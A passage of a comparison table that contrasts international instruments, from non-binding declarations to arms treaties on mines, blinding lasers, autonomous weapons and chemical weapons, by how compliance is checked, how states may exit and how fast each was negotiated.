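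| Checking | States report on themselves, about every four years | Usually none beyond further meetings | Meetings and national reports; no inspectors so far | From annual reports (mines) to inspectors (chemical weapons) |
| Exit | Unnecessary, since states may ignore it | At any time, without notice | One year's notice; a state at war stays bound until the war ends | Six months' notice under the mine ban, and not during a war |
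| Speed | About 18 months from first draft to adoption | Months | Under three years from adoption to legal force for lasers; for autonomous weapons, no text before 2028 | 14 months from Canada's call to signature for mines; over a decade for chemical weapons |
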